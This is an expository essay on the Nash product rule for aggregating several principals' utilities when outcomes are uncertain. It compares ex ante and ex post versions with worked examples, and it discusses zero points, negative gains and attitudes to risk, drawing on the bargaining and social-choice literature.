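# Maximising the product of several principals' utilities when outcomes are uncertain

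## The product rule and the question that risk raises

The Nash product is a rule for choosing on behalf of several people. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies everyone's gains together, then chooses the option with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem, and economists later used it to rank social outcomes. Its best-known rival, the utilitarian rule, adds the gains instead. When outcomes are uncertain, the decision-maker must also average over what might happen. Under the Nash product, it matters whether they multiply before or after averaging, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. The order doesn't matter under the utilitarian rule, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

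### Utilities, zero points and gains

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf someone decides. Applying the rule requires a number for what each option is worth to each principal, usually derived from the principal's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the example of a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith can compare any two such prospects, ranks them consistently, doesn't mind swapping one part of a prospect for something he likes equally well, and has preferences that meet a continuity condition, then he has a utility function in which the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If the Buick has utility 4 and the Cadillac 10, the coin toss has utility 7. John von Neumann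 and Oskar Morgenstern had worked out this kind of utility a few years earlier. These utilities already reflect Smith's attitude to risk, so nobody needs to discount a prospect further for being risky.

Smith's utilities still represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant to them all. His preferences therefore leave the zero and unit of his utility function arbitrary, and the product rule deals with each separately.

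The remedy for the zero is to choose a zero point for each principal: an outcome from which to count, such as what happens if no agreement comes about, or the worst outcome under consideration. A principal's gain from an option is the option's utility minus the utility of the zero point, and any constant that someone adds to the utilities cancels in the subtraction. With gᵢ(x) for the gain of principal i from option x, the Nash product for n principals is

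N(x) = g₁(x) × g₂(x) × … × gₙ(x).

Some versions raise each gain to a power, so that a larger group or a stronger claim counts for more.

The product ranks options the same way whatever unit is used for each principal's utility. If one principal's gains all double, the product for every option doubles too, so the ranking doesn't change. The sum's ranking can change. Suppose that, under certainty, one option gives two principals gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 1. The sum favours the second option, 10 to 8. If the arbitrary scale for the first principal's utility is halved, the gains become (2,4) and (4.5,1), and the sum favours the first option, 6 to 5.5. The product favours the first option on both scales, by 16 to 9 and then by 8 to 4.5. To use the sum, the decision-maker therefore has to say how one principal's unit compares with another's, which the product doesn't require.

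The same example shows that the rule favours balance, since an equal split of a fixed total has the largest product. But an exchange raises the product whenever it multiplies one principal's gain by more than it divides another's, whatever the absolute amounts. So (20,1) beats (4,4), because the first principal's gain grows fivefold while the second's shrinks only fourfold.

### A rule about lotteries from the start

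Nash considered two people who could both benefit from cooperating in more than one way. He set each person's utility from not cooperating at zero and plotted every available agreement as a point, with one person's utility on each axis. Because the two can agree to let chance decide between any two agreements, the points form a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash asked which point two rational, equally skilled bargainers would settle on, and laid down three conditions. First, they never settle on a point if another available point gives both of them more. Second, if the solution to a larger problem is still available in a smaller problem contained in the larger one, it is also the solution to the smaller one. Third, if the set is symmetrical between the two people, they gain equally.

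The product rule can be derived as follows. We can rescale both utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1,1), because the units are arbitrary. No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the line from (1,1) to that point would lie inside the set, and a short way along it the product would exceed 1, contradicting the choice of (1,1) as the maximum. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two bargainers and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If the whole square were available, the first and third conditions would leave only (1,1) as the solution. By the second condition, (1,1) is also the solution for the original set.

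Nash added a barter example in which Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat; and each man attaches a utility to each item. The product is largest when Bill gives Jack everything but the box and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18, but the gains would become 14 and 4 and the product would fall to 56. Several trades give a total gain of 18, and in one of them Jack gains nothing.

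Nash pointed out that a fair bargain might itself be an agreement to use a random method to decide who benefits. If two people each value an indivisible prize at 1, giving it to either yields gains of 1 and 0, whose product is zero. Tossing a coin for it gives each an expected gain of one half, and the product rises to one quarter. The coin toss does better only when the rule multiplies the gains each person expects beforehand, because after the toss one of them has nothing and the product of their actual gains is zero.

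Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product rule from bargaining to social choice. They replaced the failure to agree with an "origin", an alternative that is among the worst for every individual. They formulated several criteria of rationality for a social ranking and proved that the product meets them. Their argument supports a ranking of all the options, whereas Nash's singles out one point. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, writes that under their rule society values a lottery by the product of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern gains over the common worst outcome. Since that kind of utility is linear in probability, an individual's gain from a lottery is the expected gain. Nash's version of the rule and theirs therefore both take each individual's expected gain before multiplying.

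Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash*, objected to the product as a standard for a whole society because a minute change for someone with very low welfare, which that person might barely notice, can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose two people gain 0.01 and 1,000, giving a product of 10. Raising the first gain to 0.02 and cutting the second to 501 increases the product to 10.02, so the rule counts the change as an improvement even though the second person loses almost half of their gain. Scale invariance makes this hard to avoid, since a rule that ignores units can depend only on proportional changes, here a doubling and a near-halving. Ng also held, with the economist John Harsanyi, that rational choice under risk requires social welfare to be linear in individual welfare, which a product of welfares is not.

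### What people judge a fair compromise

Ng's objection relies on how readers react to a constructed case. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, collected many such reactions. They told participants that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". Each proposal offered each group a stated improvement in waiting days, travelling time, the cost of a visit or years of life. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the average cost of a visit by 1, 101 and 101 dollars for the three groups, while another would cut it by 51 dollars for every group. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

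The researchers generated their scenarios mechanically to avoid picking favourable ones. Of 19,657 scenarios built from the values 1, 51 and 101, the product and the sum disagreed in only 162, under 1 per cent; with values drawn from the whole range from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17 per cent. The researchers sampled 18 of the disagreements from the first set and put each, in four versions, to three people. They repeated this under four conditions: participants saw a chart in which a proposal's area stands for its sum, a three-dimensional chart in which its volume stands for its product, both charts, or only the figures.

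| Visual aid | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the option both rules favour when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
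| No chart | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

Guessing would have given each option a third of the choices. The preference for the product over the sum is large in every row, and the chart designed around the sum did not weaken it. But in the bottom row, only 42 per cent of participants without a chart picked the option that both rules recommend, which suggests that many people were struggling with the numbers. The participants were also a select group. Each condition had 102 American online workers who had passed a chart-reading test that four in five candidates failed, and the test had taught them how to compare proposals by volume.

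Participants may be multiplying utilities, or they may be adding them and penalising inequality; Moore and colleagues do not claim that people multiply. They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality, and participants preferred the product's recommendation wherever the two rules disagreed. But at two moderate settings of the penalty the rules never disagreed, so these scenarios can't distinguish between the two explanations. The zero point is also somewhat unclear. The formula multiplies the figures as they stand, which means counting from zero improvement, while a footnote places the disagreement point at 1. In the example above, the order is the same either way: counted from 1, the even proposal scores 125,000 and the other scores zero. Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models of the time. GPT-4 chose the product's option in 60 to 67 of 72 cases and the sum's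 in none, but when the product and the sum agreed, it chose their shared option more often than chance only if the prompt described the volume calculation.

None of the proposals involved risk. Each group's improvement was an average over its members, but participants were meant to treat it as certain. Within its limits, the experiment therefore supports the product rule as a description of how people judge compromises with certain outcomes. It provides no evidence of how they would judge a proposal that might help everybody a great deal or hardly at all.

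### Before and after the uncertainty resolves

Suppose the health department's proposals were research programmes, any of which could fail. A decision-maker could evaluate them ex ante, by looking at each principal's expected gain before anyone knows how things will turn out, or ex post, by looking at the gains the principals end up with in each state and then averaging over the states. A state is one complete way in which the uncertainty might resolve. Nash's bargaining solution and the ranking of Nakamura and Kaneko are ex ante. Later writers have also multiplied the principals' gains ex post, in more than one way.

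Economists also apply the labels "ex ante" and "ex post" to unanimity. As Sprumont explains, the ex ante approach requires society to respect the preferences that individuals share before the uncertainty resolves, and the ex post approach requires it to respect the preferences they share afterwards. Under the first requirement, called ex ante Pareto, the decision-maker must rank one option above another if every principal prefers it in expectation. An option is unanimously disfavoured when another available option gives every principal a higher expected gain. For example, a sure option might give two principals 4 each, while a gamble gives them either 1 each or 9 each with even odds. The gamble is worth 5 to each in expectation, so the sure option is unanimously disfavoured, provided that both accept the odds. This holds even though both would wish they had taken the sure option if the gamble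 gave them 1 each.

Under certainty, if all gains are positive, the product rule never selects an option that is worse for everyone than another available option. If one option gives each principal more than another does, every factor in its product is larger, and so is the product. The gains must be positive because losses of 3 and 3 multiply to 9, which is more than the 4 produced by gains of 2 and 2. Under uncertainty this argument may fail, because an option can be better for every principal in expectation without being better in every state. The gamble above, for example, is better for both principals in expectation but worse for both in one of its two states. Can a rule that multiplies the gains in each state choose an option when every principal would have preferred the same alternative beforehand? If so, is that always a fault in the rule?

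## Setting the zero point and checking what the utilities measure

Changing the zero point can change how options rank, because the ranking depends on the ratios between each principal's gains from different options, and subtracting a different constant from a principal's utilities changes those ratios.

Bargaining theorists set the zero point at what each party gets if talks fail. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) does this for two artificial agents that bargain over a joint policy. It subtracts each agent's "disagreement value", which is what the agent gets if bargaining fails, from the policy's value to that agent. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) instead uses what each person would get under a uniform allocation, in which everyone has the same chance of each item. Sprumont uses each person's own worst relevant outcome, whereas Nakamura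 and Kaneko needed a single outcome that was worst for everybody. If someone's utility is 0 at their worst outcome, 5 if talks fail and 7 under a uniform allocation, then an option with utility 6 is a gain of 6, a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, depending on the zero point.

### Gains below zero

Two losses multiply to a positive number, so two principals who each lose 3 get a higher score (9) than two who each gain 2 (4). If a third principal also loses 3, the score becomes −27, so the sign of the score for a shared loss depends on whether the number of losers is odd or even. With a single loser, raising anyone else's utility lowers the score, from −5 at (−1, 5) to −10 at (−1, 10). *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) uses the product only when all utilities are non-negative, since it "makes little sense when some agents have negative utilities".

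Replacing every loss with zero is one possible fix, but it can hide a bad gamble when outcomes are uncertain. Under certainty it does little damage, because an option with a loss then scores zero and can't beat an option from which everybody gains. But consider a gamble with even odds of (−10,−10) or (6,6), which loses each principal 2 on average. If the decision-maker replaces the losses with zero before averaging, each principal seems to gain 3. The gamble then scores 9, however large the possible loss, and beats a sure (2,2), which scores 4.

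The fix is to calculate each principal's expected gain first, with losses included, and then exclude any option that gives someone a negative expected gain. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) defines Nash's solution with such a restriction, comparing products only among points that give each person at least their disagreement utility. Since the utility of a lottery is an expected value, the restriction applies to expected gains and not to every possible result. For example, a gamble with even odds of (−2, −2) or (8, 8) is allowed because each principal's expected gain is 3. Requiring that nobody ever end up below zero would exclude this gamble, although both principals prefer it to their zero points.

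Sometimes no option leaves everyone above the zero point, as when people have to share out a burden. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) handles such problems by multiplying the absolute sizes of the losses and looking for critical points on the efficient frontier, which is the set of options that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. At a critical point, small moves along the frontier leave the product roughly unchanged. Suppose two people must divide 10 units of unpleasant work, and each unit lowers the utility of whoever does it by 1. An even split scores 25, a split of 2 and 8 scores 16, and giving all the work to one person scores zero. The even split is the critical point. The decision-maker can't maximise the product over all options, because a wasteful arrangement that lowered each person's utility by 10 would score 100.

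Sprumont describes another approach to burden-sharing, for cases where people can identify their best outcome but not their worst. The decision-maker measures each person's shortfall from their best outcome and picks the option with the smallest product of shortfalls. This rule works against equality. If one outcome is best for one person and worst for the other, choosing it for certain gives shortfalls of 0 and 1, whose product is 0. A coin toss between that outcome and its mirror image gives each person a shortfall of 1/2, for a product of 1/4, so the rule selects the certain outcome, in which one person bears the whole burden.

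### When somebody gains nothing

A gain of exactly zero causes a different problem. If the third of three principals gains nothing from any option, then (1,1,0) and (5,5,0) both have a product of zero, although two principals prefer (5,5,0) and the third is indifferent. When every allocation has a product of zero, maximising the product can't separate good allocations from bad ones, so *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), on the fair division of goods, adds a refinement for such cases.

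The usual tie-break comes from Caragiannis and colleagues (2019), and *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) adapts it to problems with constraints. The decision-maker first maximises the number of people with a positive gain and then multiplies only those people's gains, so (5,5,0) beats (1,1,0) by 25 to 1. This works well when the same person gains nothing from any option, because leaving out someone who is indifferent does not harm them. But when the options leave out different people, the result can depend on the units of each person's utility, which the product normally avoids. For example, (5,2,0) beats (0,2,4) by 10 to 8, but if we double the arbitrary scale of the third principal's utility, (0,2,8) beats (5,2,0) by 16 to 10.

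Another remedy is a floor. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) requires every player's payoff to be slightly above zero, so that the program can take its logarithm. A floor used to screen options excludes both (1,1,0) and (5,5,0) but doesn't reorder the options that meet it. A decision-maker could instead raise each gain below the floor to the floor, but then the ranking can depend on the floor's height. With a floor of 0.01, (5,5,0) scores 0.25, which is less than the score of 1 for (1,1,1), but with a floor of 0.1 it scores 2.5. Under risk, this kind of floor also has to apply to expected gains, or it hides losses just as cutting them off at zero does.

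The most common remedy for zero gains is to add a constant to every gain. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) calls the result smooth Nash welfare and uses it because the plain product is sensitive to people who receive zero utility. But adding a constant lowers everyone's zero point, which can change the ranking of options that contain no zeros. For example, gains of (4,4) beat gains of (10,1.5) by 16 to 15, but lose by 25 to 27.5 after we add 1 to every gain. The ranking reverses because switching from (4,4) to (10,1.5) originally multiplies one gain by 2.5 and divides the other by about 2.7, but after the addition it multiplies one by 2.2 and divides the other by only 2.

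Adding the same constant to everybody's gains also makes the units matter. If we multiply the second principal's utilities by ten, the options become (4,40) and (10,15), and adding 1 to every gain now leaves the original winner ahead, by 205 to 176. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) avoids this by in effect starting each person with a fixed fraction of the value of their most valuable item. The units then no longer matter, but the zero point still moves, and no fixed constant suits every problem. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, well-chosen constants bring outcomes close to the core, a standard of fairness to groups as well as individuals, under two kinds of constraint. With a single packing constraint, which works like a budget, no fixed constant guarantees a good approximation.

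Only gains of zero or less cause problems for the product, so gains between zero and one need no remedy. Moore and colleagues kept all their figures at one or above because they regarded the product as degenerate below that. But for a fixed group of people, switching everyone's figures from dollars to cents turns a saving of 0.50 into 50 and multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking of options stays the same.

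### How an outcome nobody chooses can reverse the ranking

If each person's zero point is their worst outcome, it depends on which outcomes the decision-maker counts as relevant. Sprumont shows how much adding one outcome can matter. Two people, here called Ann and Bob, face two outcomes, x and y, and agree about all probabilities. Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. Each option is a lottery that yields x with probability p and y otherwise. If each person's favourite outcome is worth 1 and the other 0, Ann's expected gain is p and Bob's is 1 − p. The rule favours even odds because they maximise the product, p(1 − p).

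Now add an outcome z, which Ann finds worse than both x and y and Bob finds better than both. Ann's zero point drops to z. Suppose that, measured from z, y is worth 3 to her and x is worth 4. Bob's worst outcome is still x, so his gains from x and y remain 0 and 1. The product is now (3 + p)(1 − p), which falls as p rises.

| Probability of x | Product before adding z | Product after adding z |
|---|---|---|
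| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 2.44 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the lotteries that give x a probability below one half reverses completely. The rule now ranks y for certain first among all lotteries between x and y, where before it tied for last. Nobody's preferences between these lotteries have changed, and none of the lotteries can result in z. The ranking changes because moving from y to x now raises Ann's gain by only a third, from 3 to 4, while still reducing Bob's to zero. The same reversal happens whenever z is further below y on Ann's scale than y is below x. Bob therefore has a reason to argue that z is relevant, and Ann has a reason to deny it.

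Adding a new outcome never changes how the product ranks the old options if every person finds it at least as good as the outcome they originally found worst. This holds even when the new outcome is better than all the old ones. Sprumont proved that the only rules that have this property, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy a continuity condition are those that multiply people's expected gains from their worst outcomes, with weights that may depend on people's beliefs.

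Relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1 and then adds the utilities, lacks the property. Sprumont imagines one patient with disease A and another with disease B. For each patient, a good treatment has utility one half and an excellent one has utility 1. Relative utilitarianism is indifferent between a good treatment for A alone and a good treatment for B alone. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, the good one becomes that patient's best outcome, its utility rises to 1, and the sum favours treating B. The product ranks the two options equally in both cases, but only because each option leaves one patient with utility 0, which makes the product 0.

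Doubling one patient's utilities can change which programme has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product. Suppose one programme gives the patients expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.35. The first programme has the larger sum, 0.6 to 0.55. If the second patient's utilities are doubled, the second programme has the larger sum, 0.9 to 0.8. The first programme has the larger product on both scales, 0.08 to 0.07 before the doubling and 0.16 to 0.14 after it.

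This is an advantage only where people can identify the worst relevant outcome more easily than the best. Sprumont thinks they often can, and argues that the remaining sensitivity is not a defect peculiar to the product. His theorem implies a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result. Unless one person's preferences decide everything, no rule can respect unanimous preferences, satisfy the continuity condition and stay the same whatever outcomes are added.

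### Money, utility and attitudes to risk

The decision-maker also has to check what the numbers measure. Suppose they are amounts of money, and that each principal's own utility is the logarithm of the amount, so that every doubling is worth the same to them. Consider the expected log product, an ex post rule that averages the logarithm of the product over the states. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for two principals with amounts m₁ and m₂,

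E[log(m₁ × m₂)] = E[log m₁] + E[log m₂].

The right-hand side is the sum of the principals' expected utilities. If both principals prefer one option to another, both terms are larger for that option, so the rule ranks it higher.

In the earlier example, the choice was between a sure 4 for each principal and even odds of 1 each or 9 each. If both principals have logarithmic utility, each values the gamble as much as a sure 3, because 3 is the square root of 1 × 9. Both therefore prefer the sure 4, and the expected log product selects it too. If the same figures are already utilities, the rule uses the same arithmetic and still selects the sure 4, even though both principals prefer the gamble.

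The logarithm also has to apply to the same quantity that the decision-maker multiplies. Suppose each principal has savings of 100 and logarithmic utility over total wealth. The stakes are small compared with those savings, so both would accept the gamble. A rule that took logarithms of the winnings alone would again choose the sure 4, against their preferences.

Moore and colleagues treated dollars, days and years of life as if they were utilities. They note that maximising the product gives the same recommendations as maximising a sum of logarithms, so their participants may simply have been adding utilities that grow more slowly as the savings get larger.

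Even when nothing is uncertain, the best division depends on whether the decision-maker multiplies amounts of money or utilities. If two people divide a dollar and the decision-maker multiplies the amounts, each gets 50 cents. Suppose instead that one person's utility equals the amount received and the other's equals its square root, which makes the second person risk-averse. The product of utilities is then largest when the risk-averse person gets a third of the dollar. At an even split, moving one cent to the other person raises that person's utility by 2 per cent and lowers the risk-averse person's by only about 1 per cent. This fits the well-known general result that a person's opponent does better when the person becomes more risk-averse. Volij and Winter find the result hard to interpret because the agreed division involves no risk. If both people like risk, Nash's solution is a coin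 toss for the whole dollar, and making them fonder of risk does not change it, even though the outcome is now random.

Volij and Winter repeated the exercise with Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which people value money linearly and their attitude to risk is reflected in how they weigh probabilities. If both people are risk-averse in this sense, changing how risk-averse they are does not affect the division. The result about risk aversion thus depends partly on the theory of preference used to derive the utilities.

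The solution also depends on preferences over very bad outcomes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, showed that one bargainer can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that risk breakdown or an outcome nearly as bad, and still win a larger share against every opponent. The solution depends on how fast a person's utility rises at the agreed point relative to their whole gain, including the step up from the zero point. A decision-maker who estimates utilities only from choices among good outcomes doesn't know the size of that step, and so can't tell how large any gain is.

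Risk aversion can help a player when the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied bargaining in which possible agreements include lotteries that may leave a player worse off than no agreement would. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such a lottery, and can get them under Nash's solution. For games in which the outcome of disagreement is certain, they worked out when risk aversion helps a player, hurts the player or makes no difference.

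Suppose that a venture earns Bob 10 for certain and gives Ann even odds of winning or losing 10, and that Bob can pay Ann a fee t out of his earnings. Without a deal, both get nothing. If both are risk-neutral, Ann's expected gain is t and Bob's is 10 − t, so the product is largest at a fee of 5. If Ann instead feels each unit of loss one and a half times as strongly as a unit of gain, her expected gain becomes 1.25 × (t − 2). She now needs a fee of 2 to break even, and the product is largest at a fee of 6. Her dislike of risk has raised her fee, whereas in the division of the dollar it lowered the risk-averse person's share.

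### When the utility function itself is in doubt

So far the decision-maker has known each principal's utility function. Suppose instead that one principal has two equally likely candidate utility functions. Options A and B give gains of 3 and 1 under the first candidate, and 1 and 2 under the second. The average gain is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying all the second candidate's gains by four leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the averages become 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If the other principals gain equally from A and B, the option with the higher product changes from A to B. The choice doesn't depend on the units used for each principal's utility, but it can depend on the relative units of the candidates averaged for a single principal.

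The decision-maker could put the candidates on a common scale, for example by setting each one's best outcome to 1. The ranking would then depend on which outcome is best, as it does under relative utilitarianism. Multiplying the candidates' gains, each raised to the power of that candidate's probability, would remove the dependence on scale, and A would win in both versions of the example. But an option would then score zero whenever its gain under any candidate was zero, however improbable that candidate was.

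Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who are unsure of their own tastes. Instead of averaging a person's candidate utility functions, they keep the whole set, and the person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. They require that if no individual considers one lottery at least as good as another, society must not do so either. Suppose there is at least one pair of outcomes that all candidate functions rank the same way. Then the requirement holds exactly when, for each way of picking one candidate per person, society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. The result concerns sums, not products, and does not determine the weights. Under this approach, the principal in the example would reserve judgment between A and B, since the two candidates rank them differently.

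## Deciding where the expectation goes

After settling the utilities and their zero points, a decision-maker still has to choose whether to average over the states before or after multiplying the gains. If they multiply first, they can also take a logarithm or a root of the product before averaging.

### Four rules that agree under certainty

Let gᵢ be the gain of principal i, which can now vary from state to state, and let E stand for the probability-weighted average over states. Four rules are in use:

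- Product of expectations, E[g₁] × E[g₂] × … × E[gₙ]: take each principal's expected gain, then multiply.
- Expected product, E[g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ]: multiply the gains in each state, then average.
- Expected log product, E[log(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)]: multiply the gains in each state, take the logarithm, then average.
- Expected geometric mean, E[(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)^(1/n)]: multiply the gains in each state, take the n-th root, then average.

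If an option has only one possible outcome, averaging changes nothing, and its four scores are N, N, log N and the n-th root of N, where N is the Nash product. All of these increase with N, so the four rules rank such options identically as long as no gain is negative. When outcomes are uncertain, the units of each principal's utility still don't affect the rankings, because doubling one principal's gains adds log 2 to every option's expected log product and, under each of the other rules, multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

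A logarithm or root affects the ranking of options only if it is applied before averaging. The n-th root of the product of expected gains, for example, is their geometric mean, which ranks options exactly as the product does. Different transformations of the product can therefore give different ex post rules, but they all give the same ex ante rule.

Lumet, Bouveret and Lemaître (2012), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods under Risk*, made a related point with the outcomes (1,1) and (3,3) at even odds. Each principal expects 2, so the product of expectations (the ex ante value) is 4, while the expected product (the ex post value) is 5. Taking the logarithm of the product leaves the ranking of certain outcomes unchanged, but the ex ante value becomes log 4 and the ex post value log 3. Which value is higher therefore depends on the numbers used to represent that ranking.

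### Four options and four rankings

Suppose two principals face four options. Sure gives them utilities of (4,4). The other three are gambles at even odds. The Shared gamble gives (1,1) or (9,9), the Losing gamble gives (0,0) or (7,7), and the Opposed gamble gives (9,1) or (1,9).

| Option | Each principal's expected gain | Product of expectations | Expected product | Expected log product | Expected geometric mean |
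|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 16 | 16 | log 16 | 4 |
| Shared gamble | 5 | 25 | 41 | log 9 | 5 |
| Losing gamble | 3.5 | 12.25 | 24.5 | minus infinity | 3.5 |
| Opposed gamble | 5 | 25 | 9 | log 9 | 3 |

In the Shared gamble, each principal's expected gain is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5, so the product of expectations is 25. The product of the gains is 1 in one state and 81 in the other, for an average of 41. The logarithms of these two products average half of log 81, which is log 9. The square roots of the products are 1 and 9, which average 5.

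In the Opposed gamble, each principal also expects a gain of 5, so the product of expectations is again 25. But the gains multiply to 9 in every state, so averaging over the states has no effect. The ex post scores are 9, log 9 and 3.

No two rules rank the four options the same way. The Opposed gamble ties for first under the product of expectations and comes last under the expected product and the expected geometric mean. The expected product ranks the Losing gamble above Sure, although both principals expect more from Sure. The expected log product ranks Sure above the Shared gamble. Both rankings are examples of a general conflict between ex post rules and unanimous preferences.

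### Gains that move together

The difference between the product of expectations and the expected product has an exact formula when there are two principals. Write each gain as its expected value μ plus a deviation d that averages zero. The product of the gains in a state is then

(μ₁ + d₁)(μ₂ + d₂) = μ₁μ₂ + μ₁d₂ + μ₂d₁ + d₁d₂.

Averaging over the states removes the two middle terms. The average of the last term is the covariance of the gains, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Hence

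E[g₁ × g₂] = E[g₁] × E[g₂] + Cov(g₁, g₂).

In the Shared gamble, both deviations are −4 or both are +4, so the covariance is 16 and the expected product is 25 + 16 = 41. In the Opposed gamble, one deviation is +4 whenever the other is −4, so the covariance is −16 and the expected product is 25 − 16 = 9. The Losing gamble has a covariance of 12.25, which doubles its score to 24.5. The covariance for Sure is zero.

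If only one principal faces risk, the expected product depends only on that principal's expected gain. For example, if the second principal gets 5 for certain, the first can face any gamble with an expected gain of 5 and the expected product remains 25. With expected gains held fixed, risk raises the expected product only when the principals' gains tend to rise and fall together.

Some of this reward looks like a concern for equality. The Shared and Opposed gambles offer each principal the same odds of the same gains, and only the Shared gamble leaves the two equal. But equality can't explain why the Losing gamble beats Sure, since both leave the principals equal in every state. The Losing gamble wins because, when both principals gain the same amount g, the expected product is the average of g², and squaring gives the good state more weight than its probability warrants.

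The effect is stronger with more principals, because n equal gains of g multiply to gⁿ. With two principals, a gamble with even odds of giving everyone x or giving everyone nothing beats a sure 4 each only if x is above about 5.66. With ten principals, an x of 4.3 is enough, although each principal's expected gain from the gamble is then only 2.15.

### Each principal's own risk

The expected log product is a sum of separate terms E[log gᵢ], one for each principal, so it does not depend on whether one principal's good outcomes coincide with another's. The Shared and Opposed gambles both score log 9 because both give each principal even odds of 1 or 9.

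The rule does penalise the variance of each principal's gain, which is the average squared deviation from the expected gain. For a small deviation d,

log(μ + d) ≈ log μ + d/μ − d²/(2μ²).

The middle term on the right averages zero, and the average of d² is the variance. Adding up over the principals gives

E[log(g₁ × … × gₙ)] ≈ log(E[g₁] × … × E[gₙ]) − ½ × (Var(g₁)/E[g₁]² + … + Var(gₙ)/E[gₙ]²).

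For small risks, the expected log product is approximately the logarithm of the product of expected gains, minus a penalty for each principal equal to half the variance of their gain divided by the square of their expected gain. If a principal gets 4 or 6 with even odds, the formula gives a penalty of 0.02, and the exact figure is 0.0204. The formula is less accurate for larger risks. With even odds of 1 or 9, it gives 0.32 where the exact penalty is 0.51, and with even odds of 0 or 7, it gives 0.5 where the exact penalty is infinite.

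For positive gains, the rule has the form that Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) call ex post prioritarianism in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off. It applies a strictly concave function, which rises more slowly as utility grows, to each person's utility and adds up the results. The ex post version does this in every state and then averages the totals across states.

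One of the axioms from which Adler and colleagues derive this family requires that the comparison of two options not depend on what people get if they face the same risk under both. Suppose that a coin decides both the Shared and the Opposed gamble, and that the second principal gets 1 on heads and 9 on tails in either case. The first principal gets the same amounts as the second in the Shared gamble, and the reverse in the Opposed gamble. The two gambles have equal expected log products, and these would still be equal if the second principal got 5 for certain in both. The expected product violates the axiom, since it is 41 for the Shared gamble and 9 for the Opposed gamble when the second principal's gain varies, but 25 for both when that gain is fixed at 5.

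In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects to averaging a sum of concave functions because it overrides people's attitudes to risk even when no inequality can arise. The expected log product does this when it ranks Sure above the Shared gamble, since neither option can leave the two principals unequal.

### Inequality within a state

Fleurbaey's alternative starts from the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. He then averages this level over the states. If the concave function is φ, the equivalent is

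φ⁻¹((φ(g₁) + … + φ(gₙ))/n),

where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ and converts the average back into ordinary units of utility. When φ is the logarithm, the formula gives the geometric mean, so the expected geometric mean belongs to Fleurbaey's class of criteria.

If everyone has the same gain in a state, the geometric mean is that gain. If this holds in every state, the rule's score equals their common expected gain, as it does for Sure (4), the Shared gamble (5) and the Losing gamble (3.5). The rule therefore ranks such options as the principals do.

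Inequality lowers the score. If two principals have gains of m + h and m − h, the product is m² − h², and the geometric mean is its square root. In the Opposed gamble, m is 5 and h is 4 in both states, so the score is the square root of 25 − 16, which is 3. The gamble therefore scores the same as giving each principal 3 for certain.

The rule requires only that the gains stay in the same proportion from state to state, not that they be equal. Equality would seem an odd standard for a rule that ignores units, since gains that are equal on one pair of scales are unequal on another. If we multiply the second principal's gains by four, the Shared gamble gives (1,4) or (9,36). The geometric means, 2 and 18, average 10, which is also the geometric mean of the expected gains, 5 and 20. In the Opposed gamble the proportion changes from state to state, and the score is below the geometric mean of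 the expected gains on every pair of scales.

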